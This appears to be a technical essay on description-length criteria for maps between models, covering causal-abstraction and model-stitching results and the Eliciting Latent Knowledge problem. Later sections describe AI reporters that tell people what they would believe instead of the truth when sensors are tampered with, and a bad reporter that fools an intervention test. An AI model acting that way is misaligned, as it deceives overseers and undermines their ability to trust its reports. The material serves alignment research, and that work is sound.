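A map can have a short description, fit its evidence almost perfectly, and still carry no information about the things the agent's goal refers to. A tighter code doesn't help, because the fault lies in what the evidence requires the map to get right. Researchers who compare neural networks have found two opposite versions of this problem. Sufficiently flexible maps can match a network to almost any algorithm, while very simple maps can connect networks that have nothing in common. Penalizing description length removes many of the overly flexible maps but hardly any of the simple ones.

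### Flexible maps that fit any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, studied maps from a network's activations to the steps of an algorithm. Their field, *causal abstraction*, explains a network by showing that it works like a simpler program. Suppose a network has to decide whether "a = b" and "c = d" are both true or both false, and the proposed algorithm works out a = b as a separate step. An invertible *alignment map* φ rewrites one layer's activations as new variables and reserves some of them for the answer to a = b. The test is a swap:

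1. Run the network on a base input and rewrite the layer's activations with φ.
2. Run it on a source input, and copy the source's reserved variables over those of the base input.
3. Convert the result back with φ⁻¹ and run the remaining layers.
4. Make the same swap in the algorithm, and compare the two outputs.

*Interchange-intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps on held-out inputs after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. When the output is true or false, guessing gives 50%.

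Sutter and colleagues prove that if φ can be any invertible map, every algorithm for a task can pass this test perfectly on every network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, as texts and digital images can.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activations that lead to it without a tie.
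- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, with at least one spare unit per layer.
- The network solves the task.

The map in the proof stores the whole input in every variable, which is possible because a single real number can encode the index of any input. A swap then creates a combination of values that the network never produces by itself, so φ⁻¹ can map it to any activations that lead to the required output. Sutter and colleagues call this an extreme form of overfitting.

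A description-length penalty counts against this map only if the code is suitable. Written as a table with an entry for every swap, the map is at least as long as the answers it supplies. But a short program can also compute it by searching for the input that produced the activations, running the algorithm, and searching for activations that give the right output. The map's Kolmogorov complexity given the network is therefore little more than the length of the algorithm. The search can take exponentially long, so a limit on running time would normally exclude this program.

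The experiments used maps that gradient descent can learn. The network trained on the equality task had three layers of 16 units. Linear maps (rotations and reflections) lost much of their accuracy at the third layer, while a ten-layer invertible network used as the map was nearly perfect at every layer. On an untrained network, the most complex maps still scored over 80%.

Sutter and colleagues also tested Pythia language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is Juana. The algorithm first determines which of the two people is giving, then names the other. Nonlinear maps reached 100% on randomly initialised models of every size tested, from 31 to 410 million parameters. The two smallest models don't learn the task even after full training.

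Simpler maps became accurate as the model trained. The 410-million-parameter model started to solve the task at around step 3,000. An eight-layer map was nearly perfect throughout training, while maps with one or two layers became perfect only later in training. Linear maps came close to perfect only on the fully trained model, and their accuracy followed the model's performance most closely.

### Pricing the flexible maps

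Sutter and colleagues conclude that there is no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy once maps can be nonlinear. They cite Voita and Titov's description-length probes as one earlier attempt at a similar problem, which they consider unsolved. A two-part code at least measures both complexity and accuracy in bits, and one of Sutter and colleagues' experiments has a known answer to check it against.

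The task in that experiment is to evaluate "(a = b and c = d) or (c = d and e = f)". One algorithm computes the two bracketed expressions. Another computes "c = d" and "a = b or e = f", and always gives the same final answer. Sutter and colleagues trained a network to use the bracketed expressions in its second layer. With linear maps, the bracket algorithm scored perfectly in that layer and the other scored about 75%, but with nonlinear maps both scored nearly perfectly.

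The table gives the description lengths of these maps for the 1.28 million swaps used in training, with the standard parameter count. These lengths are based on the assumptions that near-perfect maps make no errors and that each of the nonlinear map's ten layers contains two networks with 16 hidden units each, giving the map about 8,200 parameters in total.

| Algorithm | Map | Map term, kilobits | Data term, kilobits | Total |
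|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets (the one in use) | linear | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Brackets (the one in use) | nonlinear | 84 | 0 | 84 |
| Alternative | linear | 3 | 1,038 | 1,041 |
| Alternative | nonlinear | 84 | 0 | 84 |

Without a map, encoding either algorithm's outputs would take 1,280 kilobits. The best total for the true algorithm is 81 kilobits shorter than the best for the alternative, so the two-part code identifies the true algorithm, which the accuracy of nonlinear maps does not. The parameter count gives only a rough estimate of a nonlinear map's length, but the true length would have to be nearly 30 times smaller than that estimate to change the result.

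Code length can also be used to detect memorisation. Sutter and colleagues tried an algorithm that copies *a* to a variable, and none of their maps scored much above 50% on held-out swaps. A nonlinear map trained on only 1,000 swaps got over 99% of those right. But predicting 1,000 true-or-false answers can save at most 1,000 bits, enough to encode about 200 parameters, and the map has thousands. With 1.28 million swaps, its training accuracy was at most 55%, which saves only about 9 kilobits.

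The untrained network is a harder case. An accuracy of 80% saves 0.28 bits per swap, or 356 kilobits over 1.28 million swaps. A ten-layer map for 16 units takes about 57 kilobits on the same assumptions as before, so it shortens the total although the network has learned nothing. This is possible because untrained layers preserve most of the input, and the map can compute the equalities itself. The map's description length becomes informative only when the designer compares it with that of a map from the trained network.

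A map that does the computation itself is useless for explaining a network, but an agent that needs U(φ(x)) can use it if the answer is right for new states. One of Sutter and colleagues' tests addresses this directly. Their main experiments used different sentences for training and testing but let them share names. When the test sentences also used different names, no map worked on the untrained model, while the nonlinear map on the trained model was still perfect.

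A two-part code misses this difference if all the evidence uses the same names. Suppose the untrained model's map takes 500 kilobits and makes no errors on familiar names. The answer to each swap is one of two names, so the map saves one bit per swap. After 500,000 swaps, the savings equal the map's length, and the experiments used a million. If each block of a prequential code introduced new names, relearning would add to the code length every time. For a world model, the blocks could introduce new rooms or objects.

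Parameter counting is too crude for these language models. The largest has 1,024 dimensions in each state, and the linear map needs 262,144 parameters, or about 2.6 megabits, to select half of them. A million swaps can save only 1 megabit, so parameter counting would rule out even the linear map on the trained model. Learning speed is more informative. On the untrained 31-million-parameter model, the map's loss stayed on a plateau until after step 6,000. One pass through the million swaps takes about 3,900 steps, so a prequential code that used each swap once would end before the map had learned the task.

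### Simple maps that fit unrelated content

In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) found that a stitching layer can give accurate results while carrying the wrong content. They trained a sender to recognise ten background colours in images that contained nothing else. The receiver had learned to read greyscale handwritten digits with 99.0% accuracy. They then trained the stitching layer, a single 1×1 convolution with normalisation before and after it, on the plain colour images, with each colour assigned to a digit. The stitched network reached 100% accuracy at every layer they tried, although neither the images nor the sender's states contained any information about the shapes of digits.

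Smith and colleagues also got this result without a sender. They replaced its states with ten random vectors and thousands of noisy copies of each, and the digit classifier again matched its normal accuracy. With 1,000 such clusters, an ImageNet photo classifier scored 100% when the join was before its fourth residual block or later, compared with 76% on real photographs, but it scored under 5% when the join was before the first or second block. They also fed the states of a photo classifier into a network trained to recognise ten birds by their songs. They assigned each kind of photograph to a bird, and the stitched network scored 88.4% at the last join, compared with 78.0% for the birdsong network on real recordings.

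Smith and colleagues explain these results by clustering. A trained classifier groups its states by class, so the stitch only has to send ten clusters to ten places that the receiver already classifies as different digits. When they widened the noise around each random vector until the clusters began to overlap, accuracy fell from 99.7% to 96.0%. They also stitched a digit classifier to itself with every label shifted by one, so that a 7 counted as an 8, and this worked at the later layers too. The labels used in training entirely determine which cluster is matched to which digit.

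Such a map has a short description under any of the codes in the earlier sections. Before the receiver's second residual block, the states have 64 channels, so the convolution has 4,160 parameters and takes about 33 kilobits for 60,000 images, compared with 199 kilobits for sending the labels without a map. Before the last layer, with 512 channels, a full affine map would take 2.1 megabits, but ten clusters need a map of rank 9 at most, which takes 77 kilobits. A program can be even shorter, because Bob has the sender's states and can find the clusters himself. Besides the program, Alice needs to send only log₂ 10! ≈ 22 bits to tell him which cluster goes with which digit.

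A description-length penalty can't reject this map without also rejecting legitimate maps of the same size. Smith and colleagues tried an L1 penalty on the stitch, comparing a mismatched pair (a colour sender and a digit receiver) with the colour network stitched to itself. With a weak penalty, both scored nearly 100%. With a penalty ten times stronger, the mismatched pair scored higher than the self-stitched network at four of the six joins. A penalty a hundred times stronger than the weak one damaged the performance of both.

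The two-part rule can even favour the wrong map. In another test, the images showed digits on coloured backgrounds, and each digit always had the same colour. The receiver relied on shape. It scored 99.5% when stitched to itself before its first residual block, while a sender trained only on plain colours scored 99.9% when stitched to the receiver in the same way. If these error rates also held on the 60,000 training images, the total description would be about 2.8 kilobits shorter for the colour sender's map than for the receiver's map to itself.

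The fault is in the data term. A label with ten possible values carries at most 3.3 bits per example, and colour provides all of that information when it always agrees with the digit. Using more classes helps only a little. With 1,000 classes, each label carries up to 10 bits, but assigning the clusters to classes takes only about 8.5 kilobits in total.

Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) saw an earlier sign of this in *Model Stitching*, where they stitched 16 small image classifiers to one another at every pair of blocks. Nearly every sender layer worked when stitched to any receiver layer that came proportionally earlier in its network, although they had expected layers to match only at similar depths. They suggested that either later layers keep far more detail about the image than people assume, or the stitch "hacks" the receiver with unrealistic states that happen to give the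 right class. To test for hacking, they measured how far the stitched states were from the receiver's normal ones. The distances were usually larger than for stitches trained to match those states, but not by enough to decide between the explanations. Balogh and Jelasity's later work with detectors, discussed above, supports the hacking explanation.

### Asking the map for more than a label

One remedy is to require the map to predict all of the receiver's activations. Two handwritten 7s produce different activations in a digit classifier, and a plain colour can't predict the difference. Suppose each of 384 activations has a variance of 1, with 0.3 of it within a class. A map that uses only the class leaves errors with a variance of at least 0.3. If the right map reduces that variance to 0.1, it saves 0.79 bits per activation, or about 300 bits per input, roughly 90 times as much as a ten-way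 label can contain.

The designer should score the match at the join directly instead of checking whether the outputs are correct. When Balogh and Jelasity scored their directly matched maps this way, the share of corresponding layers they identified rose from 66% to 92.5% in ResNet-18, but only from 12% to 25% in the vision transformer.

Layers near the output are the most difficult, because a classifier's states there contain little besides the class. Matching the states at several layers after the join doesn't solve this. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, trained a sender on photographs with a few added pixels whose colour gave away the class. The sender did only slightly better than chance on ordinary photographs. It still produced outputs close to a normal classifier's own when it was stitched to that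 classifier at deep layers and tested on images with the added pixels. This happened with all four training targets, including direct matching and functional latent alignment.

Full activations also help only if each pair comes from both models observing the same situation. Smith and colleagues connected an encoder trained on pictures of clothing to a decoder trained on digits. In one version, they repeatedly paired each clothing state with a digit state to make the distances after stitching as small as possible, and the decoder drew clear digits from pictures of clothes. Choosing the pairs to suit the map can therefore make unrelated models appear to agree.

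### Separating cues that always occur together

If colour and digit always agree in the evidence, no code can determine which one the map should follow, so the designer has to change one while keeping the other fixed. On images with random background colours, a map that relies only on colour is wrong nine times out of ten. If it gives its chosen digit a probability of 0.999, the errors take almost 12 bits per image on average. About 240 such images, only 0.4% of the evidence, would therefore cancel the 2.8-kilobit advantage calculated above.

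Interventions inside the models serve the same purpose. To test a bridge, the designer can change part of the new model's state, translate the result, and check whether the old model would have predicted that change. The theorem shows that unrestricted maps can pass every such test, so interventions have to be combined with a penalty on the map's description length and with tests on held-out objects or places.

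Athanasiadis and colleagues look for image differences that barely affect the sender's activations. For each training image, they start from random noise and adjust it over 200 steps until the sender's activations at the join are almost the same as for the original image. They then train the stitch on these altered images, using the receiver's response to them as the target, and test it on ordinary images. If the receiver also responds similarly to each altered image and its original, the stitch works. If the sender's activations leave out something that the receiver uses, the receiver responds differently to the two images and the stitch learns the wrong mapping.

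For the sender that relied on coloured pixels, agreement with the receiver's normal outputs quickly fell to chance as the join moved deeper. The method also largely stopped stitches from exploiting added pixels that neither network had seen in training. It works only when the training target comes from the receiver, so training on the correct labels gave the same misleading results as before.

The same idea fits into a two-part code. If an image and its altered version give the same new state but different old states, any map from new to old must be wrong about at least one of them, however many parameters it has. In practice, this violates the theorem's condition that no two inputs share the same activations. The new states match only approximately, so an extremely precise map could still tell them apart, but encoding that precision makes the code longer.

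The method can also reject good maps. Athanasiadis and colleagues found that agreement also fell, though less steeply, for networks trained on the same images from different starting weights. Agreement was highest between networks trained to resist deliberately misleading images, so some of the mismatch probably comes from quirks in how ordinary networks respond to strange inputs. With one large transformer, matching the receiver's outputs failed even when they stitched the model to itself. They tested only image classifiers, and no independent standard of similarity exists to check the results against.

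### Controls for a stitched map

The standard control is a random sender, but its results need careful interpretation. Hernandez and colleagues found low accuracy with random networks except at some joins near the ends. Smith and colleagues, however, passed plain colour images through an untrained sender into the digit classifier and again got 100% at every layer. A linear classifier could also read the colours perfectly from the untrained sender's states, so the labels were too easy to predict for the test to show whether the sender had learned anything. The useful figure for a bridge is how many more bits the trained model saves than an untrained one with the same architecture, family of maps and data.

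Shuffling the pairs gives two further controls. If the designer pairs each new state with an old state from a random situation, a fitted map should save nothing on held-out pairs, and any saving means information has leaked between the two sets. The designer can also shuffle only within each class, which preserves the shared label but destroys any other relation between the paired states. Smith and colleagues trained one of their clothing-to-digit stitches on pairs shuffled within classes, and it drew blurred but recognisable digits, probably averages of each class. If a map fitted to such pairs encodes the old states almost as well as the real map, the real one carries little more than the class.

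None of these tests is certain to reject a map that reports what a human observer would believe instead of what is true, because the two can agree on all the evidence.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The map works equally well on an untrained sender | The map does the computing, or the labels are too easy | Compare the bits saved with trained and untrained senders |
| Accuracy collapses on new names, objects or places | The map has memorised particular items | Hold out whole groups, and introduce new groups in each prequential block |
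| Maps to incompatible algorithms are all nearly perfect | The family of maps is too flexible | Compare total description lengths, starting with linear maps |
| The stitched model beats the receiver on its own task | The map may be using an easier cue | Collect cases in which the cues disagree |
| Pairs shuffled within classes give almost the same code length | The map carries only the class | Encode full activations, at an earlier layer if necessary |
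| Outputs are right but the states at the join are abnormal | The map exploits quirks of the receiver | Use direct matching and score the error at the join |
| Inputs that look identical to the new model look different to the old one | The new model ignores something the old one tracks, or one of them reacts oddly to unusual inputs | Add such inputs to the evidence, and check the result on natural examples |

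## When the truly shortest map is the wrong one

Even a perfect compressor, which would give every map its ideal description length, could lead the designer to the wrong map, because the shortest rule that fits the evidence need not be the intended one. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) give a small example in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*. The intended rule accepts any run of 0s followed by an equally long run of 1s. If the evidence covers only strings of up to four digits, a rule that accepts just 01 and 0011 makes no errors. Listing two strings can take fewer bits than describing the general pattern, but the list rejects 000111 and every longer string that the intended rule accepts.

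They also prove a theorem about rules that use irrelevant input. Suppose the right answer depends on only one part of the input, and the shortest fitting rule allowed to use the whole input is strictly shorter than the shortest fitting rule that uses only the relevant part. Then the shorter rule gets at least one training case wrong when the irrelevant part is removed. Otherwise it would fit all the training cases using the relevant part alone, so the shortest rule restricted to that part couldn't be longer. The theorem holds for any valid code, including the ideal one.

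Their experiments show the same tendency in transformers trained to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions. During training, a planted cue elsewhere in the written calculation always matched the answer. Across six cues, models that read the whole calculation scored at least 99.7% when the cue matched the answer and between 0.3% and 14.7% when it no longer did. Models that saw only the current subproblem still scored between 86.0% and 99.7%.

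### Direct translators and human simulators

The same thing can happen to a bridge if the old model's only information about the world comes from sensors. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, gives the standard example, in which an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor takes the camera's observations and a planned sequence of actions and forecasts what the camera will show. The system picks a plan whose forecast looks good to people. Under some plans, a thief takes the diamond and leaves a picture of it in front of the camera, so the forecast looks fine. The predictor's internal state must reflect the picture, because the forecast depends on it.

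People state the goal in their own terms ("the diamond is in the vault"), so they need a *reporter*, which turns the predictor's state into answers to their questions. A reporter is a bridge from the predictor to the human model of the world. Christiano and colleagues compare two:

- The *direct translator* finds the parts of the predictor's state that correspond to human concepts. If the predictor records what is at each position in space, the translator searches the positions for the diamond and reports whether it is inside the vault.
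- The *human simulator* takes only the actions and the forecast video from the predictor, and works out what a person who saw them would believe.

The training questions are about scenes that people understand, so both reporters answer all of them correctly. They differ when people cannot detect the tampering. The translator then reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it is safe.

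Mistakes in the training answers make things worse, because the simulator reproduces them and the translator doesn't. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes that an AI system can learn to predict, every system that performs optimally under all conditions is a simulator of the evaluator. Even when the training answers are perfect, a training method that doesn't favor any one of several equally capable systems may still produce the simulator if the evaluator would make mistakes anywhere outside training. Both theorems assume that people and the AI system share the same variables, so the problem arises even when their concepts don't differ.

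A description-length rule picks the shorter reporter. But the usual evidence for bridges, paired states from the two models, favours the simulator even before length is considered. In a scene with undetected tampering, the old model's recorded state represents the diamond as present. The simulator matches that record exactly, and the translator's correct answer counts as an error.

### Which reporter is shorter

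Suppose the training answers contain no mistakes. The simulator has to specify the whole human model, a method of inference, and a way to extract the video from the predictor. The translator only has to define each relevant concept in the predictor's terms, so it is probably shorter when the predictor is small.

However, the simulator's length depends mainly on the human model, while the translator's can grow with the predictor. Christiano and colleagues imagine a reporter that has to count the people in a room. If the predictor works with rigid bodies, the definition of a person may be manageable. The definition may get longer if the predictor works with molecules, and longer still with atoms or fields, until simulating a human observer takes fewer bits than translating. They admit that this example isn't very realistic and that the progression can't continue forever, but they expect other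 mismatches between concepts to have a similar effect.

The bridge rule favours the simulator more than this comparison suggests. It measures the map's description length *given both models*, so the human model adds nothing to the map's length. The simulator then needs only a short script that extracts the forecast video, runs the human model on it and returns the resulting state, while the translator must still specify how the two sets of concepts correspond.

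The translator can be short if the predictor has variables close to the human concepts. Naming one of 10¹³ variables takes only about 43 bits, so a translator that checks whether two particular variables are equal would need about 86 bits for the names and a few more for the comparison. That could be less than the simulator's script. Whether the ideal rule picks the right reporter therefore depends on how the predictor represents diamonds.

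### Compressing the predictor's state

The theorem about irrelevant input suggests hiding the forecast video from the reporter. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reports that Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer, as well as an entrant known as "P", won prizes for proposing a version of this in a competition on eliciting latent knowledge. A separate model compresses the predictor's state into a summary Z, from which the reporter must be able to answer a large set of questions. Training either makes Z as small as possible or penalises it if another model can reconstruct the video from it. The hope is that a reporter without the video can't work out what people would believe, so honest answers are the best it can give.

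The organisers' counterexample puts the human simulator inside the compressor. The compressor has the full state, so it can work out which worlds a person would consider possible after seeing the video, and how likely each would seem. It groups these worlds by their answers to the questions and encodes the answers with the best code for their distribution. For 20 yes-or-no questions, the summary Z then needs no more than about 20 bits, and it holds no information about the video beyond what the answers imply. If the reporter had to do the translation instead, the summary would be longer, because it would have to keep details of the predictor's state that mean nothing to people. The shortest summary therefore reproduces human errors, and a better compressor would produce something closer to that summary.

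The organisers don't know, however, whether this encoding is computationally feasible, since the simplest version has to enumerate every possible world. They also think the proposal makes a bad reporter's job harder. Approximations that need little compute exist in some settings, but assuming that one exists here is an extra pessimistic assumption. In practice, they expect the best compressor to translate directly in some places and imitate people in others. The ideal rule would allow the enumeration, but a time limit might exclude it.

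### Conditioning, computing time and interventions

One reply is to measure the reporter's description length given the predictor but not the human model. References to the predictor's variables then stay short, while the simulator's description has to include its model of a person. This helps less if the predictor also forecasts what people will say and do, because it then contains a model of human beliefs that the simulator can refer to.

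Several prize-winners proposed conditioning on an earlier reporter instead. The designer trains a series of increasingly complex predictors, each with its own reporter, and counts only the bits needed to change one reporter into the next. Suppose each update to the translator takes 200 bits and a switch to the simulator takes 600. The method then keeps the translator at every step, even though ten updates take 2,000 bits in all. The organisers' counterexample is a predictor that acquires a second, very different way of representing the world. If translating the new representation takes 1,000 bits at once, keeping the old translator and adding a simulator for the new part takes fewer bits.

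Penalizing computation as well as length looks more promising. To answer even one question, the simulator must do inference in the human model, while the translator can reuse the predictor's inference. But with 10¹³ variables, looking up the answer may itself take a lot of computation, and inference in the human model may be easy for every scene in the training set. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether some set of harder scenes would give the translator a lasting advantage.

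Eliciting Latent Knowledge also considers penalizing the reporter for using results that the predictor computes late. The predictor computes the video last, so a reporter that simulates what a human would believe after watching it should receive the largest penalty. This fails if a thief first rigs the camera perfectly and only later decides whether to steal the diamond. What people will believe is then settled before the theft is decided, so a reporter that answers as early as possible will give the human belief.

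Abram Demski's winning proposal uses interventions. The designer finds the smallest change to the predictor's state that flips the reporter's answer to one question, reruns the later computation, and asks a person whether the reporter's other answers are still plausible. A bad reporter can pass this test by monitoring one small part of the state. It simulates a person when that part looks normal, but if the part has been altered, it decodes the alteration as a hypothetical and simulates a person answering questions about that hypothetical. Altering the monitored part is a tiny change, so the search for the smallest change will find it.

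This trick takes extra code. If it adds 250 bits to a 600-bit simulator, the total is 850 bits, which is shorter than a 1,000-bit translator but longer than an 800-bit one. The replies make the simulator longer, and some may make it longer than the translator, but none guarantees this.

### Reinterpretations that make every answer true

Excluding the simulator would not be enough, because a translation that looks honest can still use the wrong dictionary. The training answers are like a set of sentences, and the reporter is like a dictionary that assigns each word to some part of the predictor's state. Gödel's completeness theorem says that every consistent set of sentences in first-order logic is true under some interpretation, and a large predictor has many parts that such an interpretation could use. The dictionary could assign "diamond" to the predictor's representation of something else,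 as long as the teacher's answers all come out true.

A length penalty removes most of these dictionaries, because reassigning 1,000 concepts arbitrarily takes log₂ 1000! bits, or about 8,500. But the penalty doesn't remove dictionaries that follow a short procedure, such as working out what the teacher would say and then searching for an assignment that makes it true. It also can't choose between maps that differ only by an exact symmetry, such as swapping de Blanc's two identical rooms. The designer wants the answers to be true under the *intended* interpretation, and neither the map term nor the data term measures that.

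### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, approach translation without measuring description length. They ask when a concept in one model is guaranteed to be a function of the concepts in another. Suppose that two models make the same predictions about two observable things, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different hidden variables, Λ in the old model and Λ′ in the new one. Λ is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions:

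- **Mediation:** X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, so it accounts for everything they have in common.
- **Redundancy:** either X₁ or X₂ alone is enough to determine Λ.

Temperature is an approximate example. In a gas at equilibrium, you can infer the temperature from any sizeable chunk, and once you know the temperature, the detailed states of two well-separated chunks are nearly independent.

If Λ is a natural latent and Λ′ satisfies mediation, then Λ is a function of Λ′. By redundancy, Λ can be computed as f₁(X₁) or as f₂(X₂), with the same result. Given Λ′, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are also independent. Two quantities that are always equal can be independent only if they are constant, so Λ is constant given Λ′, which makes it a function of Λ′. An agent with de Blanc's temperature goal would therefore have a bridge to any new model that meets these conditions.

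No weaker conditions give the same guarantee. The new model could use either X₁ or X₂ as its hidden variable, since both satisfy mediation. A concept that is a function of every possible Λ′ must therefore be a function of each observable alone, which is the redundancy condition.

Real concepts meet the conditions only approximately. Let ε_med be the error in mediation for Λ′, measured as a Kullback-Leibler divergence, and let ε_red be the largest uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing one observable. Then the uncertainty about Λ given Λ′ is at most

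ε_med + 2ε_red bits.

Wentworth and Lorell's example is a coin flipped in two batches of 1,000, with every bias equally likely. The concept is whether heads or tails is more common in the first batch. Knowing the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the concept. Since the flips are exactly independent given the bias, knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of average uncertainty. The concept has only two possible values, so the best guess from the bias is wrong at most 6% of the time.

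The theorem guarantees that a translation exists but doesn't compare the lengths of the programs that compute it. The proof suggests one program that is short given both models, which uses the new model to predict X₁ and then applies the old model's f₁, as the human simulator does. When the theorem's conditions hold exactly, this program gives the same answers as a direct translation, because the observations reveal the concept. The two programs can still disagree about states outside the models' shared distribution, and either could be shorter.

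Undetected tampering violates the redundancy condition. If a thief fools all the sensors, no observation determines whether the diamond is in the vault, so the theorem gives no guarantee about the diamond. "What the sensors show" may satisfy both conditions. The error bound is also an average. If tampering occurs in one scene in 1,000, complete uncertainty about the diamond in all those scenes adds only 0.001 bits to the average.

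### Approximation error and criterion error

A designer who ends up with the simulator needs to know which kind of error led to it. In an *approximation error*, the ideal rule would have chosen the intended map, but the proxy ranked another map first. In a *criterion error*, the ideal rule itself chooses the wrong map given the available evidence. If a better compressor moves the choice towards the intended map, the problem was the approximation, but if it moves the choice away, the problem is the rule or the data.

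If both reporters answer every training question correctly, only the map terms differ. The table gives these terms in bits for two predictors.

| Predictor | Reporter | Crude code | Better code | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Direct translator | 1,500 | 400 | 300 |
| Small | Human simulator | 900 | 700 | 600 |
| Large | Direct translator | 1,500 | 1,200 | 1,000 |
| Large | Human simulator | 1,900 | 700 | 600 |

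With the small predictor, the crude code selects the simulator and the better code selects the translator, so choosing the simulator was an approximation error. With the large predictor, the crude code selects the translator, but only because it wastes 1,300 bits on the simulator and 500 on the translator. The better code and the ideal rule both select the simulator. The crude code's inefficiency hid a criterion error, so improving the compressor makes the outcome worse.

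Labeling mistakes can produce a criterion error even with the small predictor. Suppose people miss the tampering in 0.2% of the training scenes and so mislabel them. The simulator reproduces these wrong labels, while the translator has to list each one as an exception. At 10,000 scenes, the 20 exceptions take about 205 bits, and the translator's ideal total is still about 95 bits shorter than the simulator's. At 15,000 scenes, the 30 exceptions take 308 bits, which is more than the translator's 300-bit advantage, so the ideal rule switches to the simulator.

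To prevent a similar switch to complicated but unreliable cues, Marty and colleagues suggest limiting the data. Correcting the labels is better for a bridge, because a small sample may also fail to rule out cruder maps.

Accurate labels can also correct the choice for the large predictor. If the 10,000 scenes include 44 in which a later inspection revealed tampering that people had missed, the simulator's exceptions take about 404 bits. That is more than its 400-bit advantage, so the ideal rule chooses the translator. In this case, the original error came from the data. If nobody can carry out such inspections, the evidence cannot distinguish the two reporters, and the error comes from using length to break the tie.

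To make this diagnosis, the designer has to know which map is the intended one. A simulated vault that records where the diamond is, together with a hand-written translator, would provide test cases. Even there, the ideal column of the table is unknown. If the better code selects the simulator for a large predictor, the designer can't rule out that someone will later write the translator as a 500-bit program, which would show that the approximation was at fault.
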